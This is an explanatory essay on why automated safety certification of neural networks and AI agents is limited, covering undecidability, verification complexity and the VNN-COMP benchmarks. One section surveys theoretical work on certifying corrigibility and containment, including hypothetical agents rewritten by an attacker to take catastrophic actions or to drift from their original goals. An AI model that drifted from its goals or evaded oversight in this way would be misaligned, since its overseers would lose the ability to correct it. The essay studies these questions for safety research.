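# The Limits of Automated Safety Certification for Learned Systems

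## What does it mean to certify a learned system as safe?

An automated safety certifier is a program that takes a machine, a description of its environment, and a safety rule, and returns a verdict on whether the machine will ever break the rule. Engineers routinely use these programs on integrated circuits. Researchers now also apply them to neural networks, including a family that issues turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions.

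Two limits affect how reliable a safety verdict can be. Some questions about safety have no algorithm that always answers them correctly. People can test a system instead, but any finite number of tests leaves some chance of failure. Stating these limits exactly requires a few terms, which are easier to remember with a toy example.

### Learned systems, and a cart

A *learned system* gets its behaviour from parameters that a training algorithm fitted to data, rather than from instructions written by hand. The standard case is a neural network, a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple function to each result. In most of what follows, that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

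*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. In the first, every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and a line of algebra shows that the network computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for the inputs 4 and 9, and it is hard to tell what function it computes. Training tends to produce weights like those in the second network, which is why people want a program to do the checking.

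Now the example. A cart is d metres from an obstacle. Once a second, a network with a single ReLU neuron takes d as its input and moves the cart forward by

v = 2 − ReLU(2 − 0.5d)

metres. When d is more than 4, the number inside the brackets is negative, ReLU returns zero, and the cart moves 2 metres. When d is 4 or less, the expression simplifies to 0.5d. So v = min(2, 0.5d): the cart travels at full speed while it is far away and covers half the remaining distance once it is close. During the same second the obstacle may approach by w metres, which makes the new distance d − v − w. A crash means that d is zero or less.

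### What the certifier needs to know

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual setup, in which a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and outputs yes or no depending on whether the property holds. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property.

An *environment class* is the set of environments that a safety claim covers. For the cart, one class contains only the still obstacle, with w = 0 in every second. A larger class lets w take any value from 0 to 0.01. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) includes the environment in the problem to make the assumptions about it explicit. A verdict of "safe" has no definite meaning without an environment class, because the same cart can be safe in one class and unsafe in another.

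A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For the cart, it is that d stays above zero at every second. Other specifications are much harder to write. Bollig points out that it would be incredibly challenging to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who managed it would probably no longer need the network. Researchers therefore tend to specify something narrower, for example that small changes to a picture do not change its label.

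Many specifications for neural networks cover a single use of the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual form, which requires that if the input lies in one given set, the output lies in another. The 45 aircraft networks, for example, each have 300 neurons and turn five numbers about the state of the aircraft into scores for five possible advisories. They are among the benchmarks of an annual contest for verification programs, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The contest checks ten properties of these networks, and none covers a whole flight. The cart's specification does cover the whole run, so it involves the network, the cart and the obstacle together. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifications at this level. They observe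 that a rule requiring a vehicle to keep a minimum distance from other objects is easy to state, and can be stated without referring to any component that uses machine learning.

The cart's rule is also a *safety property*, a term narrower than "safe" in ordinary speech. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, used it for a statement that something will not happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definition now in general use, which treats a run of the system as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. The cart's rule meets this definition because nothing the cart does after d reaches zero can undo the crash.

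A liveness property, by contrast, requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the cart at some point comes within a metre of the obstacle." A cart that has not yet done so has not violated the property, because it still could. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety part with a liveness part, so a safety verdict covers only part of what an owner might want. For example, a cart that stays parked facing a still obstacle can meet its safety requirements without doing anything useful.

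### Why the cart never hits a still obstacle

Set w = 0 and suppose that d is positive. Because v is the smaller of 2 and 0.5d, it is never more than 0.5d. The new distance is therefore

d − v ≥ d − 0.5d = 0.5d > 0.

The distance shrinks by at most half each second, so after n seconds it is at least the starting distance divided by 2ⁿ, which is above zero for every n. For example, a cart that starts 10 metres away goes to 8, 6, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, getting closer without ever touching.

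The condition "d is positive" is an *invariant* because it holds at the start and every step preserves it, so it always holds. Lamport distinguishes two senses of the word in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024). In the weaker sense, an invariant is true in every state the program reaches. An *inductive* invariant must also remain true after a step from any state that satisfies it, including states the program never reaches. For a cart that starts at 10 metres, "d is not 3" is an invariant only in the weaker sense, because the sequence above skips 3 but a cart at 5 metres would move to 3. The inductive kind is the useful one for certification because anyone can check it by looking at a single step, and the result covers an unlimited number of steps. From here on, "invariant" means an inductive invariant.

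That makes the invariant a good *certificate*, evidence that someone can check separately from the search that found it. Someone given the claim "this cart is safe" and the formula d > 0 needs to confirm only that the starting distance satisfies the formula, that one step preserves it, and that no crash satisfies it. These checks are enough even if the sender guessed the formula.

For realistic machines, the formula is harder to guess than the cart's one-line inequality, so researchers have begun to train a second neural network as the certificate. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes how a learner proposes a certificate and a verifier checks it. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, cersyve, requires this check for nine control tasks whose states consist of two to six numbers, compared with one for the cart. The verification program must prove,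 for all states within fixed bounds, that the certificate respects the safety constraint and that no step leads out of the region the certificate marks as safe.

### Why a run can reveal a crash but cannot establish safety

If the obstacle moves towards the cart at one centimetre a second, so that w = 0.01, the proof fails, because the new distance is only guaranteed to be at least 0.5d − 0.01, which is negative when d is small. This alone doesn't show that the cart crashes, but running the system from 10 metres does. The distances after each second, rounded, are 7.99, 5.98, 3.97, 1.98, 0.98, 0.48, 0.23, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 metres, and in the eleventh second the distance falls below zero.

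Those eleven seconds are what *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) calls, using the standard term, a *bad prefix*: a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into an acceptable run. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, every violation of a safety property has one.

An observer who watched for only ten seconds would have seen no crash, just like someone watching the cart with the still obstacle. Safe and unsafe runs can both begin with ten uneventful seconds, or with ten thousand. Watching is enough if a machine returns exactly to an earlier safe state under fixed conditions, since it must then repeat itself forever, but the cart never does this because its distance keeps shrinking. The inequality established safety in the still case, and no amount of watching could have done so.

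Computability theory has terms for this lopsidedness. A *decision procedure* for a class of questions is an algorithm that always stops with the right yes or no answer for every question in the class. Long division is one for questions of the form "does x divide y?". A class of questions is *decidable* if it has a decision procedure. It is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm confirms every yes but may run forever when the answer is no. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Computability Theory* works through the textbook example, the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Running the program confirms every yes, but no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

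Detecting a crash is like detecting that a program halts. Given a controller and an environment as programs, together with a starting state, a certifier can simulate them and return "unsafe" at the first crash, but if no crash ever comes, the simulation never ends. Being unsafe is therefore semi-decidable. *Computability and Complexity* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives a theorem that a class is decidable exactly when one algorithm can confirm every yes case and another can confirm every no case, because a computer can run both side by side until one of them answers. Simulation confirms the unsafe cases, so deciding safety also requires an algorithm that confirms every safe case. Rice's theorem (1951) implies that no such algorithm exists if the systems to be certified include all possible programs.

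### Deciding, proving and testing

People use the word "certify" for three activities, and a limit on one of them is easily mistaken for a limit on the others.

*Deciding a class* means writing a single program that returns the right verdict for every case in it, for instance for every one-neuron controller that could be put in the cart and every constant speed of the obstacle. Only classes can be decidable or undecidable in a meaningful sense. Any single case has a correct answer, and one of two trivial programs, "print safe" and "print unsafe", prints it, even if nobody knows which. The MIT notes illustrate this with the question of whether the decimal expansion of π contains n sevens in a row. No one knows the answer for n = 1,000, yet the class of all such questions is decidable. If π contains runs of sevens of every length, a program that always prints "yes" is correct. Otherwise there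 is a longest run, and a program that prints "yes" up to that length and "no" beyond it is correct. One of these programs works, but mathematicians cannot currently tell which.

*Proving one system safe* means finding an argument for that particular system, as with the still obstacle. No undecidability theorem forbids this. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one. "It never stops" is a safety property of this program, and for over three centuries nobody knew whether it held. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem settled the question for this program, but the general halting problem remains undecidable. Someone working case by case cannot promise in advance that the search for a proof will succeed.

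*Testing* means running the system a number of times and inferring how often it fails. The result is a statement about probability, such as an upper bound on the failure rate, and it depends on how the tester chose the situations. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) objects to relying on testing in safety-critical uses because it samples finitely many points and cannot guarantee that all inputs satisfy the property. Testing also covers only a certain *horizon*, the number of steps a claim is about. Suppose an engineer tests the cart against the creeping obstacle a thousand times, for ten seconds each, from starting distances of 10 metres or more. All thousand tests pass, and the results are correct for ten seconds. They are worthless as evidence about an hour, because the obstacle closes the gap at one centimetre a second and every one of those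 carts would eventually crash if the engineer let it run.

### Two ways for a certifier to be wrong

A certifier is *sound* if it never passes an unsafe system, and *complete* if it passes every safe one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a program that searches for counterexamples and returns "safe" when it finds none is also complete. It passes every safe system, because there is no counterexample to find, but it also passes any unsafe system whose flaw the search missed. A certifier that is sound and complete and always stops is a decision procedure, so on an undecidable class every certifier must lack at least one of soundness, completeness and guaranteed termination.

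Most designers who care about safety give up completeness and allow a third verdict, "unknown". The cart example shows how a safe system can receive this verdict. Suppose the obstacle is still and d is anywhere from 1 to 4. A crude certifier might work out that v lies between 0.5 and 2, subtract the two ranges as though d and v were unrelated, and conclude that the new distance lies between −1 and 3.5. The true range is 0.5 to 2, but the calculation ignores the fact that v is large only when d is large. The calculation is valid but too coarse to rule out a crash, so the certifier should return "unknown".

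In the 2026 competition, a tool earns 10 points for correctly proving that a property holds or correctly finding a violation. It gets nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input, and the organisers run the network on that input to check whether the property fails. There is no comparable check for a "holds" verdict that no other tool refutes, except on a few benchmarks designed to have known answers.

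## Why can no program decide safety for every system and every environment?

If a crash is going to happen, a long enough simulation will reveal it. The hard part of deciding safety is confirming that no crash will ever happen. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will run forever. The same limit applies to deciding whether the cart is safe if the obstacle's movement can depend on a program.

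### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Suppose a program H solved the halting problem, so that it could always determine correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a second program, G, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. G loops forever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "runs forever". When G runs on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H returns, so H is wrong about G and cannot exist.

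*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that no algorithm can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops. Simulation confirms every program that does stop, so combining it with such an algorithm would decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Rice's theorem extends the result from stopping to almost everything a program does. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has a property S, provided that S is *semantic* and *non-trivial*. A semantic property depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives an example of a property that is not semantic and can be checked by counting, namely whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.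 A non-trivial property is one that some programs have and others lack. If every program had S, or none did, a program that always prints the same answer would decide it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that the theorem rules out an algorithm that is right about every program, but leaves open what people can establish about a particular one.

To prove this, suppose that a program which loops forever on every input lacks S (if it has S, use "not S" instead), and let b be a program that has S. For any program P, write a new program that runs P, discards the result, and then behaves like b. If P stops, the new program computes the same function as b and so has S. If P runs forever, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks S. An algorithm that decided S would therefore decide whether P stops.

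### A cart that is safe exactly when a program never stops

Proving the result directly for the cart, using the same trick, is cleaner because a crash is not an output of a program. The cart keeps the controller v = min(2, 0.5d) and starts 10 metres from the obstacle. In the environment E(P), the obstacle carries a computer that runs some program P, one step per second. The obstacle stays still while P is running and moves 0.5 metres towards the cart every second after P stops.

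If P never stops, the obstacle never moves, and the invariant d > 0 shows that the cart never crashes. If P does stop, the new distance after each later second is

d − min(2, 0.5d) − 0.5.

From 10 metres, the distance falls to 7.5, 5, 2.5 and 0.75 metres over the first four seconds, then drops below zero in the fifth. A cart that is already closer than that crashes at least as soon. So the cart is safe in E(P) exactly when P never stops.

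If some certifier always stopped with the right verdict for this cart in any environment E(P), we could use it to find out whether any program P stops. We would give it a description of E(P), which is the text of P with a few lines wrapped around it. "Unsafe" would mean that P stops, and "safe" would mean that it runs forever. This would decide the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such certifier exists.

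The controller has one neuron and stays the same throughout, so the undecidability comes entirely from the environment class. The movements in that class are simple, since the obstacle either stays still forever or waits n seconds and then moves at a constant speed. If engineers described each environment by the number n, or by the word "never", a certifier could determine safety directly from the description. The problem becomes undecidable when the description can be any program.

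The difficulty also depends on the certifier having to judge each environment separately. It is easy to show that the cart is not safe in *every* E(P), because some programs stop. A cautious certifier could ignore P, assume the obstacle might start moving at any moment, and always return "unsafe". It would never pass an unsafe case, but it would also reject all the safe ones.

P can be short and easy to understand. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. With that program in the obstacle, the cart is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture was still an open question in November 2026, though computers have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. When Pérez-Acle tested such a program for a million steps, it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without finding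 a counterexample. The same kind of test on a program based on a false conjecture, that every square is below one million, found a counterexample at step 1,001.

### The same construction inside the system

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) moves P from the environment into the agent. Corrigible agents are AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off, and this part of the paper considers agents that an attacker may have rewritten. Proposition 4 concerns EVERBAD, the set of all pairs of an agent and an environment in which the agent has some chance of ever violating corrigibility. For a given P, Nayebi constructs an agent that takes one catastrophic action if P stops and otherwise idles, and pairs it with a dummy environment. The pair belongs to EVERBAD exactly when P stops, so no algorithm can determine for every pair whether it belongs to EVERBAD.

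This version would not work with the cart's controller, because the agent has to be able to run P, and not every kind of neural network can. Together, the two constructions show that safety can be impossible to certify even for a one-neuron controller, if the class of environments is rich, and even in a trivial environment, if the agent may be any program.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) had already applied the construction to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They consider a function Harm(R, D), meant to determine whether a program R will harm people when it runs on D, the state of the world. They then define a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I, runs T on I, and then executes a routine that harms people. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops, so nobody can write a correct Harm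 function that always gives an answer. HaltHarm is fixed and only its input varies, so here too the difficulty comes from the state of the world.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its language includes an operation that harms people. They conclude that the problem of containing it is incomputable. This step is much weaker than the theorem, because a machine that *can* run any program need not run every program it encounters, let alone do something harmful afterwards. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), makes this point, arguing that engineers could in principle build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

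Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether a machine is intelligent, but they omit the theorem's condition that the property be semantic. Fox argues that intelligence is probably not semantic, because people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each query, even if its answers were the same. If intelligence depends on speed, Rice's theorem does not apply to it. Intelligence could still be undecidable, since Fox also proves that some non-semantic properties are. The theorem about harm is unaffected, because its proof does not use Rice's theorem.

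Whether the cart crashes *within 1,000 seconds* depends on how quickly P stops, and a certifier can decide whether it does by simulating 1,000 seconds.

### Would a more powerful certifier help?

Nayebi's Corollary 1 covers certifiers with outside help. Researchers have proposed oversight protocols in which AI systems assist a human judge, for instance by debating each other. Nayebi models such a protocol as an *oracle*, a black box that correctly answers every question of some fixed kind. A certifier with an oracle for the halting problem could decide the original EVERBAD. But if the agents can use the oracle too, no machine with that oracle can decide their halting problem or the version of EVERBAD that covers them.

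That part of the corollary is correct, but its second claim puts the new set in the wrong place in the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which sorts questions by their logical form. At level Σ₁, the question is whether *some* n passes a test that an algorithm can carry out. At level Π₁, it is whether *every* n passes. Higher levels alternate "some" and "every" more times. For an oracle at level Σₖ, Nayebi puts the set at Πₖ₊₁, but it belongs on the Σ side because "the agent ever misbehaves" means that there is some time at which it misbehaves.

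The slip is in the paper's appendix, where the proof gives an "at every time" formula for the safe pairs, which lie outside the set, and then assigns that formula's level to the set itself. The right level for the set is Σₖ₊₁. The case k = 0 shows that the printed level cannot be right. The oracle then adds nothing, and simulation already confirms every pair in EVERBAD. If EVERBAD were also at level Π₁, a second algorithm would confirm every pair outside it, and the two together would decide it, which Proposition 4 rules out. The correction leaves the undecidability intact but reverses which verdict can always be confirmed. With k = 0, a watcher can confirm every catastrophe, whereas the printed level would mean that an algorithm could confirm every safe pair.

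### Real computers are finite

The halting problem involves programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. If the obstacle's computer has m bits of memory in total, it has at most 2ᵐ possible states. A program that has not stopped after 2ᵐ steps must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. A certifier can simulate that many steps and always return the right verdict. The objection is therefore correct for any fixed m, and the cart's safety is decidable.

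This can take far too long. With only 300 bits, 2ᵐ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves that no method can avoid this in every case. For any certifier that is always right about whether a program misbehaves within T steps, one can write a program that runs the certifier on the program's own text, misbehaves if the answer is "safe", and does nothing if it is "unsafe". If the certifier answers early enough for the program to act on the answer within T steps, the answer is wrong. The certifier must therefore run for roughly T steps on this program, even though the program's text grows only with the number of digits in T. Setting T to 2ᵐ gives the exponential running time. A similar argument shows that the certifier needs roughly as much memory as the machines it checks.

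Pérez-Acle also tested this by running eight certifiers on programs written to defeat them, with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The certifier that simulated the whole budget was right every time, and the other seven, including one that simulated half the budget, were wrong every time. All of this concerns the worst case, and a certifier may still quickly handle most of the programs it is given.

Gumbau Mezquita answers the finiteness objection differently, using Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can confirm every logical statement that is true in all finite structures. For a simple version using the cart, suppose that the obstacle's computer has m bits of memory and that the obstacle stays still if the memory runs out. Whether the cart is safe is computable for each m, but whether it is safe *for every m* is the halting problem again, because a program that stops uses a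 finite amount of memory and will therefore stop on any large enough computer.

This answer works only if the safety claim has to cover machines of every size. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying general AI needs such a claim, since the guarantee must hold for whatever configuration it adopts next. Yet its hardware would have an upper limit, and any known limit makes the question decidable. Pérez-Acle's argument about the computation required is the stronger reply, because it applies even when the machine's size is known.

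### Proving one machine safe

People can settle single members of an undecidable class, as Wiles's proof about the Fermat program showed. A programmable pocket calculator can run any program that fits in its memory, but nobody concludes that it is impossible to prove a calculator safe. CSER similarly notes that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The undecidability result also does not stop designers from discarding the designs they cannot prove safe and building one that they can.

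The objection is sound when the person who needs the proof also chooses the system, but it is much weaker when someone else supplies the system. Nayebi's certifier has to judge whatever agent an attacker leaves behind. In Pérez-Acle's setting, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper must approve or reject each one before it runs. The gatekeeper could require a proof with every program, but would then have to reject safe programs that lack one.

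In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) specify a class that contains, for every program, an AI system that simulates the program and switches to a different goal if the program stops. No algorithm can decide, for every system in this class, whether it will keep its original goal forever. They say that oversight must therefore include checks during operation, because complete certification in advance is impossible. There may be good reasons for such checks, but this theorem does not provide one for a particular system that someone has already proved safe.

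### Allowing the answer "unknown"

A certifier that may return "unknown" avoids the contradiction, but Pérez-Acle shows that it must always fail to pass some safe systems, and gives a method for finding one such system.

To apply the recipe to the cart, let C be any sound certifier. The obstacle's computer runs C on a description of the cart and the obstacle, including the obstacle's own program. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can obtain its own text. The obstacle approaches the cart if C returns "safe" and otherwise stays still. If C returned "safe", the cart would crash and C would not be sound. So C never returns "safe", the obstacle never moves, and the cart is safe.

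The program that C misses is about as long as C. Pérez-Acle built one for each of four sound certifiers, which were between 64 and 409 characters long, and the construction added fewer than 950 characters each time. Listing the missed program as a special exception creates a new certifier that misses a different safe program. Every sound certifier misses infinitely many safe programs. These programs need not be beyond human understanding. Anyone who knows that C is sound can follow the argument above and conclude that this cart is safe, and a different certifier could pass it.

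Such cases seem contrived, and Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that they are rare among programs that nobody designed to be difficult. The simulations covered 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, 32 steps missed 0.2%, and 128 steps missed none. These figures probably understate how often short runs miss unsafe programs, because they exclude the programs that Pérez-Acle's methods could not classify, which are likely to include the hardest ones. Random programs also have little in common with trained networks or an attacker's code.

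### What the theorem forbids and what it permits

By the theorem, if a class contains E(P) for every program P, no algorithm can meet all three of these conditions: it accepts every case in the class, it always stops, and it always returns the correct verdict, "safe" or "unsafe".

Random choices do not help. Suppose a certifier tossed coins and was right with probability at least two thirds in every case. An ordinary algorithm could then work through the possible sequences of tosses until one verdict had more than half of the total probability, and that verdict would always be right. So no certifier can achieve a small chance of error in *each* case, which qualifies the remark by Alfonseca and colleagues that the best anyone can hope for is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. A certifier can, however, make errors in only a few cases, or make none and sometimes return "unknown".

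The theorem permits a program that eventually reports every crash but may run forever when there is none. It also permits correct verdicts up to a fixed horizon, which Nayebi proposes as a way forward, and correct verdicts over unlimited time for a narrower class of environments. Sound certifiers that give up completeness are also possible. One example is the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects all others, including some harmless ones.

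## Which kinds of neural network can be checked, and at what cost?

The undecidability proofs for safety rely on a component that can run any program for an unlimited time. A feed-forward network, such as the one that drives the cart, cannot do this, because it passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers and then stops. Recurrent networks and transformers accept inputs of any length, and some of them can simulate any program. How hard a network is to check depends largely on this difference and on how precisely it stores numbers.

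Checking a feed-forward network here means determining whether any input in a given set produces a forbidden output in a single use. Checking a network in a loop with its environment, where its outputs affect its later inputs, is a further problem.

### Turning a ReLU network into inequalities

Bollig's three-neuron network, which computes the larger of two inputs x₁ and x₂, is small enough to check by hand. Its neurons and output are

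a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₂), c = ReLU(−x₂), y = a + b − c.

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. This is true, since the larger input is at most 1. A program that does not know what the network computes can look for a violation by listing the conditions it would have to meet:

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, y = a + b − c, y > 1.2.

Each neuron adds a choice between two cases. The neuron with output a is "on" if x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, which gives a = x₁ − x₂, and "off" otherwise, which gives a = 0. The other two neurons work the same way.

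The result is a formula in *linear real arithmetic*, the language of linear equations and inequalities over the real numbers, joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". This language is decidable, so an algorithm can answer every question of this kind about a ReLU network. Bollig's proof of decidability uses automata that read real numbers digit by digit, as infinite words.

A more direct procedure checks the on/off combinations one at a time. Fixing the state of every neuron leaves only a list of linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Three neurons give eight combinations. With a and b on and c off, y equals x₁, which cannot exceed 1.2. With only b on, y equals x₂, which also cannot exceed 1.2. The other six combinations either contradict x₂ ≥ 0 or apply only when x₂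 = 0, and none allows a violation.

With n neurons there are 2ⁿ combinations. For an aircraft network's 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Why no known method is always fast

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that finding a violation in a ReLU network is *NP-complete*. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. For a ReLU network, the proposed solution can be a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off, which can be checked by solving one linear program.

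Checking whether a network can produce a forbidden output is hard because the problem can encode 3-SAT, the logic puzzle of finding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "p or q or not r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(r − p − q) returns 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network's first output adds up one such neuron per clause, so it is zero exactly when every clause is true. A second output checks that every input is exactly 0 or 1. It adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, and this expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. If the forbidden output is "both totals are zero", the network can produce it exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

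Any 3-SAT puzzle can be encoded as a ReLU network to check, so a checker that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for those puzzles. The 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues includes 100 networks that encode such puzzles, with one hidden neuron per clause and two per variable.

A violation is easy to confirm by running the network on the input that causes it, but proving that no violation exists may require covering exponentially many cases.

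The *Reluplex* paper also introduced a tool of the same name, which postpones splitting neurons into cases. It temporarily allows mismatches between a neuron's input and output, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into "on" and "off" cases only when repairs keep failing. Its successor, Marabou (2019), handles more kinds of network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first checks of the aircraft networks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished.

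### Bounding the output

The best current tools start with *bound propagation*, which calculates limits on what each neuron can output. The simplest version passes ranges through the network. In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so a lies between 0 and 1. b also lies between 0 and 1, and c is always 0 because −x₂ is never positive. Adding the ranges puts y between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.2, the verdict is "unknown".

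Like the range calculation for the cart, this method is sound but incomplete. It treats a and b as independent, but they can't both be 1, because a reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0 and b reaches 1 only when x₂ is 1.

Straight lines keep track of some of these connections. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. This gives a ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Because x₂ is never negative, b is exactly x₂, so

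y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

The bound has improved from 2 to 1.5, but it is still too high. Only neuron a is uncertain, so the tool splits on it. If a is on, y = x₁, and if a is off, y = x₂. Both are at most 1, which proves the specification with two cases instead of eight.

This combination is called *branch and bound*. For ReLU networks it is complete if the arithmetic is exact, because splitting every uncertain neuron leaves only linear programs. But computers round their calculations, which is one source of errors in verification tools.

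The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, refines both steps. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines. Any line αz with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below ReLU(z), but the choice of slope affects what can be proved. For example, a slope of 1 proves that y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, while a slope of 0 proves only that y ≥ x₂. The tool searches for good slopes automatically. The β stands for multipliers that include the condition defining a case, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, in the calculation of the bounds. A graphics processor handles many cases at once.

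### Smooth and quantised networks

Some networks replace ReLU with a smooth curve such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), or tanh. Linear real arithmetic cannot express the exponential function in these curves. The logician Alfred Tarski found a decision procedure for statements about real numbers that use addition and multiplication, and asked whether one exists when exponentials are also allowed. If one does, questions about sigmoid and tanh networks are decidable, because they can be written as such statements. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), Isac, Zohar and colleagues proved that for one particular set of smooth activation functions, deciding whether a network is safe is equivalent to Tarski's problem, which was still open when they wrote.

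In practice, the risk that a check never ends arises mainly when a network's maximum output exactly equals the limit being checked. Suppose the limit is 1.2. If the maximum is 1.19, a tool can prove the limit holds by dividing the inputs into small enough pieces. If it is 1.21, a fine enough search finds a violation. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 questions in a competition benchmark of power-grid networks that contain sigmoids, sines and cosines.

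A *quantised* network stores its numbers in only a few bits, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and a program could try them all. Five 8-bit inputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations, which is feasible for a small network, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶, which is far too many to try. Verification is still NP-hard for quantised networks, because the 3-SAT encoding needs only small whole numbers. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved that if the specification may be a formula about binary words, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

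Having a finite set of possible inputs can do little to make a network easier to check, as the competition's three traffic-sign networks show. Almost all their weights are 1 or −1. α,β-CROWN, given up to 480 seconds for each specification, found violations for 36 of the 45. No tool proved any of the other nine. This may be partly because the networks use a function that jumps from −1 to 1, which straight lines approximate badly.

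### Recurrent networks

A *recurrent* network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of D numbers, its hidden state. If these numbers have unlimited precision, one of them can store a list of bits of any length. Siegelmann and Sontag used this in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1995) to simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

A network can store a list of bits as a single number s by writing them as digits in base 4, with 1 for a zero and 3 for a one. The list "one, zero" becomes s = 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. To read the first bit, the network computes 4s − 2 = 1.25 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, which gives 1. To remove that bit, it computes 4s − 3 = 0.25, which represents the remaining list, "zero". To add a bit at the front, it divides s by 4 and adds 1/4 for a zero or 3/4 for a one. Two such numbers can store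 a Turing machine's tape, one for everything to the left of a position and one for everything to the right. The network can therefore run any program, so no algorithm can decide for every such network whether it will ever produce a forbidden output.

Each stored bit takes up two more binary places, so a real computer eventually runs out of room. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that a recurrent network that stores D numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. A certifier can in principle explore every state the network can reach, but ten 16-bit numbers already allow about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ states.

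### Transformers

A *transformer*, the type of network behind most large language models, processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, its attention layers combine information from other positions, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Theorists usually ask whether any text, of any length, makes the transformer "accept". This is a safety question if accepting means producing a forbidden output. It is so difficult because the text can be any length. If the length were capped and the arithmetic had finite precision, a certifier could try every text.

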